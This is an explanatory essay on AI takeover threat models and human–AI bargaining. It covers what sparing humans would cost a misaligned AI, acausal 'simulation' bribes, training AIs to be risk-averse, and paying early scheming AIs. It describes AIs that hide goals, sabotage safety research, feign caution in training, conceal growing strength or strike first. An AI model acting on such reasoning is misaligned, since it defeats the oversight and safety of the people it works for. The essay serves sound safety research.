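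People could also live comfortably and still have no say over the future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a world in which AIs hold nearly everything but let humanity survive and flourish as far as its allotted resources allow. Once the AIs were far stronger than humans, the systems needed to keep people safe and harmless would take only a fraction of that allotment. This outcome depends on the AIs caring about humanity at least a little, much as people might not want to wipe out a newly discovered civilisation of intelligent octopuses. A purely self-interested AI would leave people that much only if it would lose more by fighting them.

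## How little of the long-run future would sparing humans cost?

People need a sizeable share of today's Earth, but an AI that planned to settle other galaxies would compare their needs with everything it could ever reach, and they would be a tiny fraction of that. Most published estimates of the fraction lie between a billionth and a trillionth. The people who made them disagree much more about whether an AI would give up even that much.

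### A gap for sunlight

Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with collectors but lets through the light that would have reached Earth. Earth catches light over a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth therefore receives a fraction

πR²/4πd² = (R/2d)².

With R = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, this fraction is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the figure Eliezer Yudkowsky uses. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, which is how Yudkowsky set the price of his imaginary cookie.

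That figure assumes a gap that follows Earth exactly, so the AI would have to move each faster-orbiting collector aside at the right moment. A cruder rule would make every collector turn edge-on to the Sun whenever it crossed the strip that the line from the Sun to Earth sweeps out in a year. Seen from the Sun, Earth is 2R/d radians wide, so the strip has a solid angle of 2π × 2R/d. Dividing this by the 4π of a whole sphere gives a fraction of R/d, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The AI would lose over 90,000 times as much light as with the exact gap, but still only 0.004% of the Sun's output.

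Both calculations treat the Sun as a point, but it is about 109 times as wide as Earth, and light from its whole face converges on the planet. At Mercury's distance, the open strip would have to cover about 0.7% of the sphere to let all of that light through. But a second layer of collectors beyond Earth's orbit could catch nearly all the light that missed Earth, so the final loss could still be close to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

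An AI that expanded to other galaxies would lose very little of its total resources by sparing humans. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates that 10²¹ to 10²³ stars are within reach, and the Sun is only one of them. Losing some of the Sun's light would matter mainly because it would slow the AI's early growth. If the AI's economy doubled every month and grew in proportion to its energy supply, losing 0.004% of its energy would set it back by less than three minutes.

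### A month's delay

Paul Christiano, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI that spared humans would lose more from delay than from leaving them sunlight. An AI that built factories as fast as it could would probably ruin Earth's climate well before it enclosed the Sun, so keeping the planet fit for people would mean building more slowly. He guesses that this would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, and that killing humans would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Soares and Yudkowsky expect AI to advance much faster, and Christiano thinks their view implies a delay of hours or days.

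Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths from AI takeover, gives similar figures. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It might keep people alive by moving them into a shelter while it boiled the oceans. Preserving Earth's environment would take more, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their brains running on computers) might take about a trillionth.

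A delay uses up resources because the expansion of space carries some galaxies out of reach every year, even for a signal travelling at the speed of light. Ord calculates that the region still within reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about

3 × 1/(16.5 billion),

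or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. It amounts to about three galaxies a year out of some 20 billion. A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹.

| Delay | Fraction of reachable galaxies lost | Published estimate of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 10⁻¹² | Greenblatt on uploads; the bottom of Christiano's range |
| 1 month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | The delay that Greenblatt thinks is probably an upper limit |
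| 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The delay that he thinks is very likely an upper limit |
| 5 years | 10⁻⁹ | The top of Christiano's range |

The fraction barely depends on how fast the AI's spacecraft are. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but the AI would lose about the same proportion of it for each year it waited. The calculation relies on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. If that model is wrong, the AI might lose much less by waiting.

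Soares points out that the AI could also burn plants and animals for fuel. From memory, he says that burning a square metre of the living world releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If this brought the whole expansion forward by ten days, the AI would gain about 5 × 10⁻¹² of the reachable galaxies. Christiano treats this gain as negligible compared with the delay from keeping Earth livable.

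Even a month's delay would be a huge loss in absolute terms, about a quarter of a galaxy. But Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that a civilisation deciding how soon to set out should consider the relative loss. It would be better off waiting a year if that raised its chance of success by more than one part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, an ambitious AI should accept a month's delay to avoid anything with more than a one-in-60-billion chance of ruining its plans. A war with humans might well carry more risk than that.

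### Could humans bargain for even this much?

The ceiling on what humans could bargain for is also smaller on this scale. Christiano estimates that making humans harmless would take much less than a trillionth of a moderately advanced civilisation's resources, which is at most a seventeenth of what a month's delay would lose. If both figures are right, a self-interested AI would do better to get rid of people than to slow down for them. Bargaining power alone would then not secure human survival, even though sparing humans would take almost no resources. This inference comes from comparing Christiano's figure with Ord's. Christiano does not draw it himself, and it could easily be wrong.

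This reasoning leaves out the remaining chance, up to one in a billion, that humans would still seriously inconvenience the AI. If the AI would lose 2% of everything in that case, its expected loss would be up to 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything, slightly more than it would lose from a month's delay. Humans could then bargain for their survival, but they probably couldn't if the AI would lose only 1%.

The two figures may also apply to different times. Keeping Earth livable slows the AI most while it is still building on Earth, when it might not yet be the moderately advanced civilisation Christiano has in mind. A loss of a trillionth corresponds to less than two days' delay. An AI that needed a two-month war to defeat humans would lose more time by fighting than by taking an extra month to build its factories. By the time it could defeat them in an afternoon, it might already have moved most of its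 industry into space, and sparing them might hardly slow it down.

Humans could also ask for less. Uploading everyone would take about the maximum resources that an AI would put into fighting, by Christiano's figures. A bargain might therefore preserve people as software when it could not preserve their bodies, though many people would not regard that as surviving.

### Cheapness as a motive

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, reply that an AI would still need a reason to preserve humans, even if doing so took very few of its resources. You could easily keep 41 stones in your house, but you probably don't. Most people could spare enough sugar to feed the nearest anthill but never think to do it. Human bodies run on a trivial amount of power compared with what an AI that harvests stars would have, but the AI would still use that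 power for something else if it wanted anything more than living humans.

Similarly, if Arnault gave $77 to every cause that asked for it, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that. Yudkowsky concludes that whether Arnault will pay for a particular thing depends on whether he wants it, and that we can infer very little about this from his wealth.

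An AI with no interest in people would probably take an extra trillionth of the universe if taking it had no drawbacks, and Christiano's argument does not deny this. But even a very weak motive to spare humans could outweigh such a small gain, so the dispute is mostly about whether an AI's concern for humans would be zero or very small.

### Caring a little

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People give up far more than that to protect the environment, to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist, or to help strangers they hardly think about. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, especially about the civilisation that created it. He could accept putting the chance that an AI would care a little at 50%, but not as low as 10%. But an AI might also slightly dislike having humans around, which could be reason enough to remove them.

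How much an AI must care about humans to spare them depends on the form its concern takes. An AI that reserved a billionth of its resources for human survival could accept a five-year delay. Another AI might place a fixed value on each living person. One reader of Greenblatt's post imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of value for every person it kills and gains 1,000 for every star it uses. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing 8 million stars. The reader expects this AI to slow its expansion to keep people alive, but to give them no stars of their own.

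By Ord's figures, if 10²¹ stars are within reach, the AI loses more than 6,000 of them for every second it delays. An AI willing to give up 8 million stars would therefore wait only about 21 minutes. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person as much as roughly two stars, or 200 stars if 10²³ are within reach. Concern for humans that looks slight as a share of the universe is strong when measured per person, and it isn't obvious which measure better fits an AI's preferences.

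In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's slight concern might not be for actual people. They suppose that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them. They offer these as examples of the many ways such concern could go wrong, not as predictions.

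They also expect an AI's preferences to interfere with one another. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they could, and an AI that liked humans might similarly want to change humans. Soares therefore thinks that getting a fully developed AI to care about people even slightly, in the right way, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

These objections give more reason to doubt a good future than to doubt bare survival, since people stay alive in several of the examples. But an AI that edited everyone to suit its taste might leave nobody who was recognisably the same person. One commenter on Soares's essay suggests that an AI trained on human culture might instead learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, much as people are supposed to leave their neighbours alone. Such an AI would have less reason to change humans, because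 it would have no wish to create or improve them. Nobody has shown that training would produce this norm, or that it would last as the AI became more capable.

### Could someone else pay?

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them if it thought it might one day meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or at least for copies of their minds. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them. If storage took a trillionth of the AI's resources, even a small chance of a good price could make it worthwhile. The reader who imagined the AI with 1,000-point stars gives a 5–10% chance that dealings with aliens would make an AI care even a little. The aliens would have to mind losing humans in particular, and not accept a trillion other happy beings as a substitute.

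A human civilisation that the AI could never meet might also reward it for sparing humans. The idea goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) develops it into a detailed proposal. If humans build an AI that shares their goals and then settle much of the universe, they could run many realistic simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. When a misaligned AI takes over in a simulation, they would give it ten real planets if it protects the humans there and commits itself to leaving them alone for at least a billion years. If it harms them, it would get at most a server to run on.

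A misaligned AI that took over in reality could not be sure it was outside such a simulation. Let q be the probability it gives to being inside one. Matolcsi assumes that sparing people gains it ten planets if it is inside and loses it one planet, Earth, if it is outside. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should then spare people if 10q is greater than 1 − q, that is, if q is greater than 1/11.

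One planet looks much too low a price, however. If sparing people delays the AI by a month, it loses about a quarter of a galaxy, and ten planets would repay it only if it were almost certain that it was in a simulation. The simulators would have to offer far more. Let w be the chance that humans succeed, F the fraction of the reachable universe they would spend on rewards, and s the fraction that an AI would lose by sparing people. Across the two cases, sparing people is worthwhile for the AI if

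wF > (1 − w)s.

The number of simulations doesn't affect the result, because running more of them makes the AI more likely to be in one but divides the rewards among more AIs. If humans have a 20% chance of success and sparing them takes a month, F must be above 7 × 10⁻¹¹. Matolcsi mentions spending a billionth, about 15 times what is needed. If humans had only a 1% chance, a billionth would not quite be enough.

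Arrangements like this are known as acausal trade, because neither side can affect the other and each acts on what it expects the other to do. One of Soares's objections is that humanity's real chance of success may be far lower than people's uncertainty suggests, because the outcome may already be almost settled. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, humans would succeed in about one of every 4 × 10²² possible futures, and those who succeeded could hardly secure a single star for the others even by trading away everything they had. Matolcsi answers that the simulators could simulate histories that diverged 200 years ago, when the outcome was presumably more open.

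Soares also doubts that a successful civilisation would choose to spend its resources this way. Matolcsi replies that only some of its members would have to, and that he intends to be one of them. This helps, but the AI would still have to take the argument seriously and believe that people who had already survived would keep a promise they made when they were in danger. It could also spare people for now and decide their fate once it was clever enough to tell whether it was in a simulation. Matolcsi tries to prevent this by proposing to reward only AIs that bind themselves before they reach that point.

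### Impatient AIs and racing AIs

All these fractions assume that the AI values a galaxy reached in ten billion years as much as one reached tomorrow. If it valued the future even 1% less for each year of waiting, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of what it cared about, some 50 million times as much as the lost galaxies. Greenblatt thinks slight concern for humans might no longer be enough if a month's delay lost the AI much more than a millionth of what it cared about. An annual discount of only about 0.001% would bring the loss to a millionth.

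Impatience can also help humans, because an impatient AI has less reason to start a takeover that might take years and more reason to accept a deal that gives it something now. It would also lose more by fighting a long war, so the most it would concede to avoid one would rise along with what it loses by sparing people. Whether it preferred to spare them would again depend on whether sparing them or fighting them delayed it longer.

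Competition between AIs is more dangerous. Suppose two equally strong AIs are dividing the universe, each doubles its industry every month, and their final shares depend on how much industry each has. If protecting people delays one of them by a month, it ends up with half as much industry as its rival and gets a third of the universe instead of half. That loss, a sixth of the universe, is about ten billion times what a lone AI would lose. Even an AI that cared quite a lot about humans might refuse to accept it. If both AIs agreed to the same delay, each would lose only one part in 60 billion of its share, but each would have to trust the other not to cheat.

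An AI might also care slightly about people but never act on it. Human organisations are bad at pursuing very small, specific goals that have little to do with their main work, partly because organising anything takes effort. Greenblatt considers the same failure plausible but unlikely for an AI that was rebuilding a whole planet and could spare the attention.

### How many people would survive a takeover?

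Greenblatt combines these considerations into a rough forecast. He gives an 85% chance that an AI that took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether its own or someone else's. He gives a 20% chance that impatience, a race or neglect would defeat a small motive, which leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. After adjusting for the possibility that the AI cares a lot about keeping people alive, or does not want rapid industrial growth, he estimates about a 25% chance that its industry would kill a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

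Greenblatt adds a 4% chance of extinction because an AI actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and about a 5% chance from the takeover itself. In total, he expects extinction in about 25% of takeovers. In the other 75%, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which makes the expected death toll across all takeovers about half of everyone now alive. He counts a change made to someone without consent as death if that person would consider it as bad as dying, and he counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years.

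He calls these notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The forecast depends heavily on the 85% chance of at least slight concern, which the reader with the imaginary AI puts at no more than 10–15%. If only that figure changed, the chance that industrial growth would kill most people would be nearly 90%.

Greenblatt's forecast describes humans' fallback, meaning what they could expect without a bargain that holds. His definition of takeover excludes power that AIs gain by paying or trading with humans if they largely keep their side of the deal. If he is right, a typical person would have about an even chance of living through a takeover, and might reasonably refuse a deal that fed only a few million people. But that chance comes almost entirely from cases where AIs care about humans, expect payment for sparing them or have little interest in industrial growth. Greenblatt expects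 everyone to die if an AI has all the power and no motive to keep people alive.

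## How much more could humans keep by bargaining early?

Until an AI is strong enough to expect to win a war, humans own nearly everything. They have to work out how much to give the AI so that it doesn't try to take the rest, rather than bargain for a share of their own.

Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over everything and is risk-neutral, meaning it values that chance as much as half of everything for certain. Unless a war would destroy things it wants, it will turn down any offer below half, so humans can keep at most half.

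*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) points out several problems with offering an AI half the universe. That half would go to whatever the AI happened to want, which might be paperclips. With that much wealth, the AI might soon be able to seize the rest. It also might not believe that humans would hand over so much.

Humans have to offer the AI more if it doubts that they will keep their promise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that they will, they have to offer it 62.5% of all resources, because an 80% chance of 62.5% is worth the same to it as a guaranteed half. If it thinks the chance is 51%, they have to offer 98%. Below 50%, even an offer of everything is too little.

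### A 51% chance of $394

Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs to be risk-averse, so that they would rather have $40 for certain than a coin flip for $100. They recommend a particular pattern of preferences, in which the utility of having w dollars (how much the AI values having them) is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

The number α sets how strongly the AI dislikes risk. If α is 0.01, the AI gets a utility of 0 from nothing, 0.63 from $100 and 0.99 from $500. Its utility can't rise above 1, so it values the whole universe only slightly more than $500.

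Suppose this AI can rebel, with a 50% chance of winning an enormous fortune, or cooperate in return for x dollars. It thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will pay. Rebelling gives it a utility of almost exactly 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, or 0.5 on average. It does better by cooperating if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

Dividing both sides by 0.51 and rearranging gives

e^(−0.01x) < 1/51.

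The payment must therefore exceed 100 × ln 51, or about $393.20. Thornley and MacAskill give $394. A wage of 10 cents a day is worth that much to the AI if it values money a year from now about 10% less than money today.

If α were 0.000001, the payment would have to be 10,000 times as large, about $3.94 million, or a wage of roughly $1,000 a day. That could still be a good deal for an employer, since a superintelligent worker would probably produce far more than that. But the AI's risk aversion would be hard to detect in tests with small sums, because it would be almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001.

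The total also depends on how many copies of the AI are running and whether they care about one another's pay. If each copy cares only about its own pay, humans have to pay every one. A billion copies at 10 cents a day would receive about $40 billion a year, or 0.02% of current world output. At $1,000 a day they would receive more than twice current world output, which humans could afford only if the copies had made the economy much larger.

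Too much risk aversion can lead an AI to steal. An AI with a very high α would prefer a near-certain theft of $10 to a 51% chance of $394. If the theft had a 99% chance of success, the AI would steal if α were above about 0.07.

Humans would still have to pay a lot if the AI were not risk-averse enough, or were risk-averse in the wrong way. For example, an AI might value resources by their square root, so that four times as much is worth only twice as much to it. If it had a 50% chance of taking everything and fully trusted humans to pay, it would settle for a quarter of everything. That is much better for humans than giving up half, but it is still far more than $394. The payment in Thornley and MacAskill's example is tiny because the AI's utility has an upper limit, and a few hundred dollars brings it close to that limit.

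### When no payment is large enough

Let p be the AI's estimate of its chance of taking over, and q its estimate of the chance that humans will pay. The smallest payment that works is

(1/α) × ln(q/(q − p)).

This has a value only if q is greater than p, meaning the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to win by rebelling. Suppose α is 0.01 and the AI is 95% sure that humans will pay. If its chance of taking over is 90%, it will accept about $294. If its chance is 94%, it wants $455. At 95% or above, no sum is enough, because even a huge payment would give it only about as much utility as a successful takeover, and rebelling is at least as likely to succeed.

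An AI that is nearly sure of winning would therefore rebel unless it were even surer that humans would keep their word. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but they expect weaker AIs to exist first. The strong AI will itself have been weaker earlier in its training, when it couldn't be sure whether an apparent chance to take over was real or a test.

The same preferences make it hard for anyone else to bribe the AI. If the AI thinks humans are 51% likely to pay it $394 and a rival is at most 50% likely to pay it anything, it will choose the humans' offer even if the rival offers the universe.

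A cautious AI might still want to take over to protect what it cares about. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster that the AI could prevent only by taking over. Rebelling, which has a 50% chance of success, would reduce the risk to 10%, while cooperating would leave it at 20%. But if the AI cooperates, it expects to have its money in 51% of cases, so the chance that the disaster strikes and it has no money is only 9.8%. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, the AI still narrowly prefers to cooperate, because money it can use to offset part of the disaster is worth nearly as much to it as preventing the disaster. Paying the AI won't help if it fears that humans will switch it off and take the money back, because it couldn't use the money when the disaster struck.

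Thornley and MacAskill also see no reason why a clever AI would abandon such odd preferences. The preferences are consistent, so nobody could exploit the AI by leading it through a series of trades certain to leave it worse off. It also doesn't become more willing to gamble as it gets richer or when it faces the same gamble many times.

### Could training make an AI this cautious?

Developers may already be making their models more cautious without intending to. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest consistently made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score went with a 2–8% fall in its willingness to take risks.

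The newest models mostly show the opposite trend. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller number for certain. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral in this test. Newer models often calculate the gamble's average payoff and choose whichever option is worth more. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. More capable models therefore aren't always risk-neutral, but developers can't count on getting useful risk aversion by accident.

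Deliberately training models to be risk-averse has partly worked. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles. They then tested it on choices with astronomically high stakes, where one option stood for cooperating with humans and another for rebelling. The model chose to cooperate about 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training on worked examples of risk-averse choices. Other methods raised the figure to 52% or 39%.

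Seventy per cent is a large improvement but a poor safeguard. If an AI had a 70% chance of passing up each of ten separate opportunities to rebel, it would have less than a 3% chance of passing up all ten. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the method isn't yet reliable enough.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to act like a cautious character. They described the character in statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained the models to behave as if they were always given this description. They then tested the models on choices in unfamiliar forms, for example as part of a longer task or with words in place of numerical odds. The two Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of these cases, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on gambles. But for the two Gemma models, training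 on gambles worked as well or better, and the larger Gemma model with the cautious character turned down bets it should have taken.

All four models also became more inclined to prefer earlier rewards. This matters for bargaining because humans may want to delay payment until they can check an AI's work. If the AI wants 10% more for each year it waits, the $394 rises to about $633 for a payment five years later. If it wants 50% more, the figure is about $3,000. Those sums are small, but the same impatience would multiply a large payment too.

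No experiment can offer an AI a real chance to take over the world, so nobody can directly test whether it would take one. An AI that already had ambitious goals might also pretend to be cautious during training. Thornley and MacAskill hope that developers could teach risk aversion before an AI can pretend in this way, because it is a simple preference to learn. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose risk-aversely. This suggests that models can learn risk aversion quickly, but it doesn't show that they would keep it when the stakes were real.

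### What an early AI could sell

An AI with little chance of taking over doesn't need unusual preferences to accept a modest offer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) is about misaligned AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. It describes an imaginary AI that does all of a company's software engineering in March 2028. The AI is too weak to take over, so it hides its goals and occasionally sabotages safety research. The company never finds out, and in December it deploys a stronger misaligned AI, which eventually takes over.

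A weaker AI gains nothing from a stronger AI's takeover unless the stronger one shares its goals or chooses to reward it. The weaker AI could try to pass on its goals by interfering with its successor's training, but it would have to do so in secret, and its own developers failed to give it the goals they intended despite having far more freedom. Redwood Research therefore thinks many early AIs would have poor alternatives to a deal with humans.

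Even a risk-neutral AI could gain a lot from such a deal. Suppose an early AI has a 1% chance of controlling the future, a later misaligned AI has a 30% chance, and humans have the remaining 69%. If the early AI gave up its own 1% and helped humans reduce the later AI's chance to 10%, humans would have a 90% chance. If humans promised the early AI 5% of all resources if they succeeded, its expected share would rise from 1% to 4.5%, and theirs would rise from 69% to 85.5%. Both gains would come at the expense of the later AI, which can't make a counteroffer because it doesn't exist yet.

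The early AI might demonstrate that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging research, report security holes or reveal the signals that copies of it use to collude. In return, the company would give money to a foundation whose trustees had a duty to promote that AI's interests. The AI could spend some of the money right away on anything harmless. The trustees would invest most of it until humans had the tools to judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

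### Who can promise a share of the future?

In that example, humans promise 5% of everything. No AI company owns that much, and no present government can bind people a century from now. Billions of people might be better off if humanity made the offer, but no one can sign for humanity as a whole. A company can offer money, computing power or some influence over how it treats its models, which might satisfy an AI with modest wants. But an AI that insists on a hundredth of the reachable universe may find nobody with the authority to negotiate.

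The gains from a deal could also be too small to justify making one. If a company's monitoring already stops an AI from doing harm, the company has little reason to pay the AI to behave. If an AI wants something trivial, the company may feel obliged to provide it regardless of how the AI behaves, which leaves nothing to trade. Humans might also refuse to give resources to an AI with especially cruel goals.

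Distrust can then eliminate any remaining gain. Suppose an AI's help is worth $100 million to a company, and the AI would accept $60 million if it were certain to be paid. If it is risk-neutral and thinks it has only a 50% chance of being paid, it will want $120 million, which is more than the company would gain from its help, so no price suits both sides.

### Why should an AI believe the offer?

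Developers control nearly everything an AI sees, and they often test models in invented situations. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, told Transformer that developers have an especially strong incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment. An AI that admits to hidden goals might be retrained instead of rewarded, and it might not remember the conversation afterward, though the humans would.

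Developers could make it safer for an AI to negotiate by asking every model to bargain as if it were misaligned. An aligned model would then give the same answers as a misaligned one, so developers couldn't tell which it was until it had accepted a deal and provided evidence. They could also label genuine offers with a special mark that they never use in tests. Lukas Finnveden and two colleagues have proposed policies of this kind, under which companies would also compensate AIs they had deceived in safety tests.

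An AI that worked as an AI researcher would know how hard it is to plant false beliefs in a model, and it could also check by trying to do so in a copy of itself. Humans could fake the results of that experiment, but they would have to keep the deception consistent with everything the AI needed to know for its work. If they could deceive it about everything, its decisions wouldn't matter much, so it might as well act as though the world were roughly what it seemed. This is a reasonable argument for a capable AI, but researchers can already make models believe some plausible falsehoods by training them on many invented documents. As these methods improve, honest offers will become harder to believe.

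Even an AI that believed the offer might doubt that it could keep the money, since it has no property rights. Holding the money in a foundation would help, since the AI would then rely more on the trustees than on the company. Immediate payments that humans couldn't take back would help more. Small payments would also let a company build a record of keeping its word, which is another advantage of dealing with risk-averse AIs.

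People have begun to create such a record. Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving its developers about them. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. It accepted more than 75% of the time, and they made the donations. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it bring its objections to Fish. As Transformer reports, nobody really knows what AIs want, so it is hard to say what payment would tempt one that was seriously considering a takeover.

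Payments could also encourage the scheming they are meant to reveal. An AI that expected $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own scheming would have a reason to scheme and keep the evidence.

### How long could humans bargain on good terms?

A company has little reason to pay an AI it can fully control, and it can't offer enough to satisfy a risk-neutral AI that is almost sure to win. Deals are useful only between those two points. In Redwood's scenario, nine months separate the AI that can't take over from the one that can. If a single training run produced that whole increase in capability, humans might have only a few weeks to make a deal, or no time at all.

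An early deal also doesn't bind later AIs. If humans kept building misaligned AIs, and each one demanded a tenth of what humans still had, humans would have only 35% of what they started with after ten deals. They would do much better if they avoided building the other nine by using what the first AI revealed.

The table shows the most that humans could keep in a deal with a single kind of AI. It assumes that the AI is 95% sure humans will pay, that it gets nothing if they don't pay or if its rebellion fails, and that it gets everything undamaged if the rebellion succeeds. The last column uses an α of 0.01 and assumes that a billion copies each want their own payment, measured against one year of present world output.

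| AI's chance of takeover | Risk-neutral AI | AI that values resources by their square root | AI that values nothing much above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 98.9% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 72.3% | 99.96% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 10.2% | 99.8% |
| 99% | No deal | No deal | No deal |

If the AI is risk-neutral, humans lose most of what they could keep by bargaining as its chance of takeover rises from 10% to 90%. At 50%, they would keep just enough of today's materials to give everyone the decent minimum, and at 90% they would keep only about a ninth of that amount.

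In the bottom row, the AIs are more confident of winning than of being paid. If humans could raise the AIs' trust that they will be paid from 95% to 99.9%, a deal would become possible with all three. The risk-neutral AI would leave humans 0.9% of everything and the square-root AI 1.8%, while the most risk-averse AI would accept about $471 per copy and leave humans 99.7%.

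## Would the AI keep its side of the bargain?

An AI may doubt that humans will keep their promises, but humans have at least as much reason to doubt the AI. No court could make a far stronger AI keep its word, so if a deal gives humans half of everything, they will keep that half only while the AI would lose more by taking it than it would gain.

Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of all resources. A settlement could then give humans between 49.5% and 50.5% of resources, and the two sides agree on 50%. A year later, the AI has improved so much that it would have a 99% chance of winning. A settlement negotiated now would give humans only between 1% and 2%. If the AI demands a new deal on those terms, humans do better accepting it than fighting.

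### Why humans might fight early

Humans who expected this might prefer to fight while their chances were still even. Suppose they care about the next ten years, and the AI becomes stronger after the first. Fighting at once gives them an average of 49.5% of all resources in each of the ten years, or about five years' worth in total. The deal gives them half of all resources in the first year and at most 2% in each of the other nine, or at most about 0.7 years' worth. Even if the AI let them have everything in the first year, they would get only about 1.2 years' worth. The AI could promise them more in later years, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep that promise.

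Let Δ be the increase in the AI's chance of winning. By fighting before the increase instead of after it, humans raise what they can expect from a war by Δ(1 − d), but the war destroys d. Powell shows that if both sides care enough about the future, they will fight whenever

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The table shows how destructive a war would have to be to prevent this.

| Increase in the AI's chance of winning | Share of resources a war must destroy to deter humans from fighting early |
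|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1% |
| 5 points | 4.8% |
| 10 points | 9.1% |
| 20 points | 16.7% |
| 49 points | 32.9% |

A slower shift in power makes a deal more feasible, because the AI has more time to compensate humans before it becomes strong. If humans value each year 3% less than the one before, owning everything for about 22 years and 2% afterwards would be worth as much to them as fighting at once. But an AI that owned nothing for 22 years might struggle to grow.

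People who didn't want to gamble with their survival might accept 2% of resources if they could live on it. That would be far too little at first, but if the economy grew 30% a year, even 1% would give everyone $30 a day after about 15 years. Humans would therefore have the most reason to fight early if the AI's military power grew much faster than the economy.

States have fought for this reason. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Some historians also think Germany went to war in 1914 because it expected Russia to become too strong.

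### Why the AI might attack first or hide

An AI that expected humans to attack early would have a reason to attack even earlier. Suppose whichever side strikes first has a 60% chance of winning, and a war would destroy 10% of all resources. Each side can then expect 54% from a surprise attack, and no settlement can give both sides that much. Powell treats this as another kind of power shift, since a side that keeps negotiating gives the other a chance to strike first.

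The AI could also hide its growing strength until it was too late for humans to respond. This might work, but humans who couldn't see what the AI was doing might attack on suspicion. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses research by Debs and Monteiro, who argue that uncertainty about a hidden build-up can start a war even when no build-up exists. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had no active nuclear weapons programme. An AI that had stopped improving would therefore need to prove it, and humans might reasonably wonder whether it had moved its research elsewhere.

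### Why AI could make power shifts worse

Goldstein expects large power shifts between humans and AIs for three reasons. AI models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power, and companies have strong commercial reasons to keep adding both. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. Finally, AIs could do AI research, so each improvement would speed up the next. States rarely gain on one another so quickly, and a fast shift leaves the declining side little time to find allies or negotiate.

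The evidence about sudden jumps in AI abilities comes from tests, whose scores can jump simply because they give no credit for nearly right answers. Such a jump doesn't show that an AI's chance of winning a war would jump too. But that chance could change suddenly even if the AI's abilities improved smoothly. For example, it might rise a great deal when the AI's robots could first make chips without human help.

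Some agreements would make the AI stronger. Goldstein's main example is a right to self-improve. An AI with almost any goal would want to become more capable, and humans would want to stop it for the same reason. An off-switch causes the opposite problem, since accepting one would make the AI weaker. States face similar difficulties when they bargain over land that gives its holder a military advantage, such as the Golan Heights.

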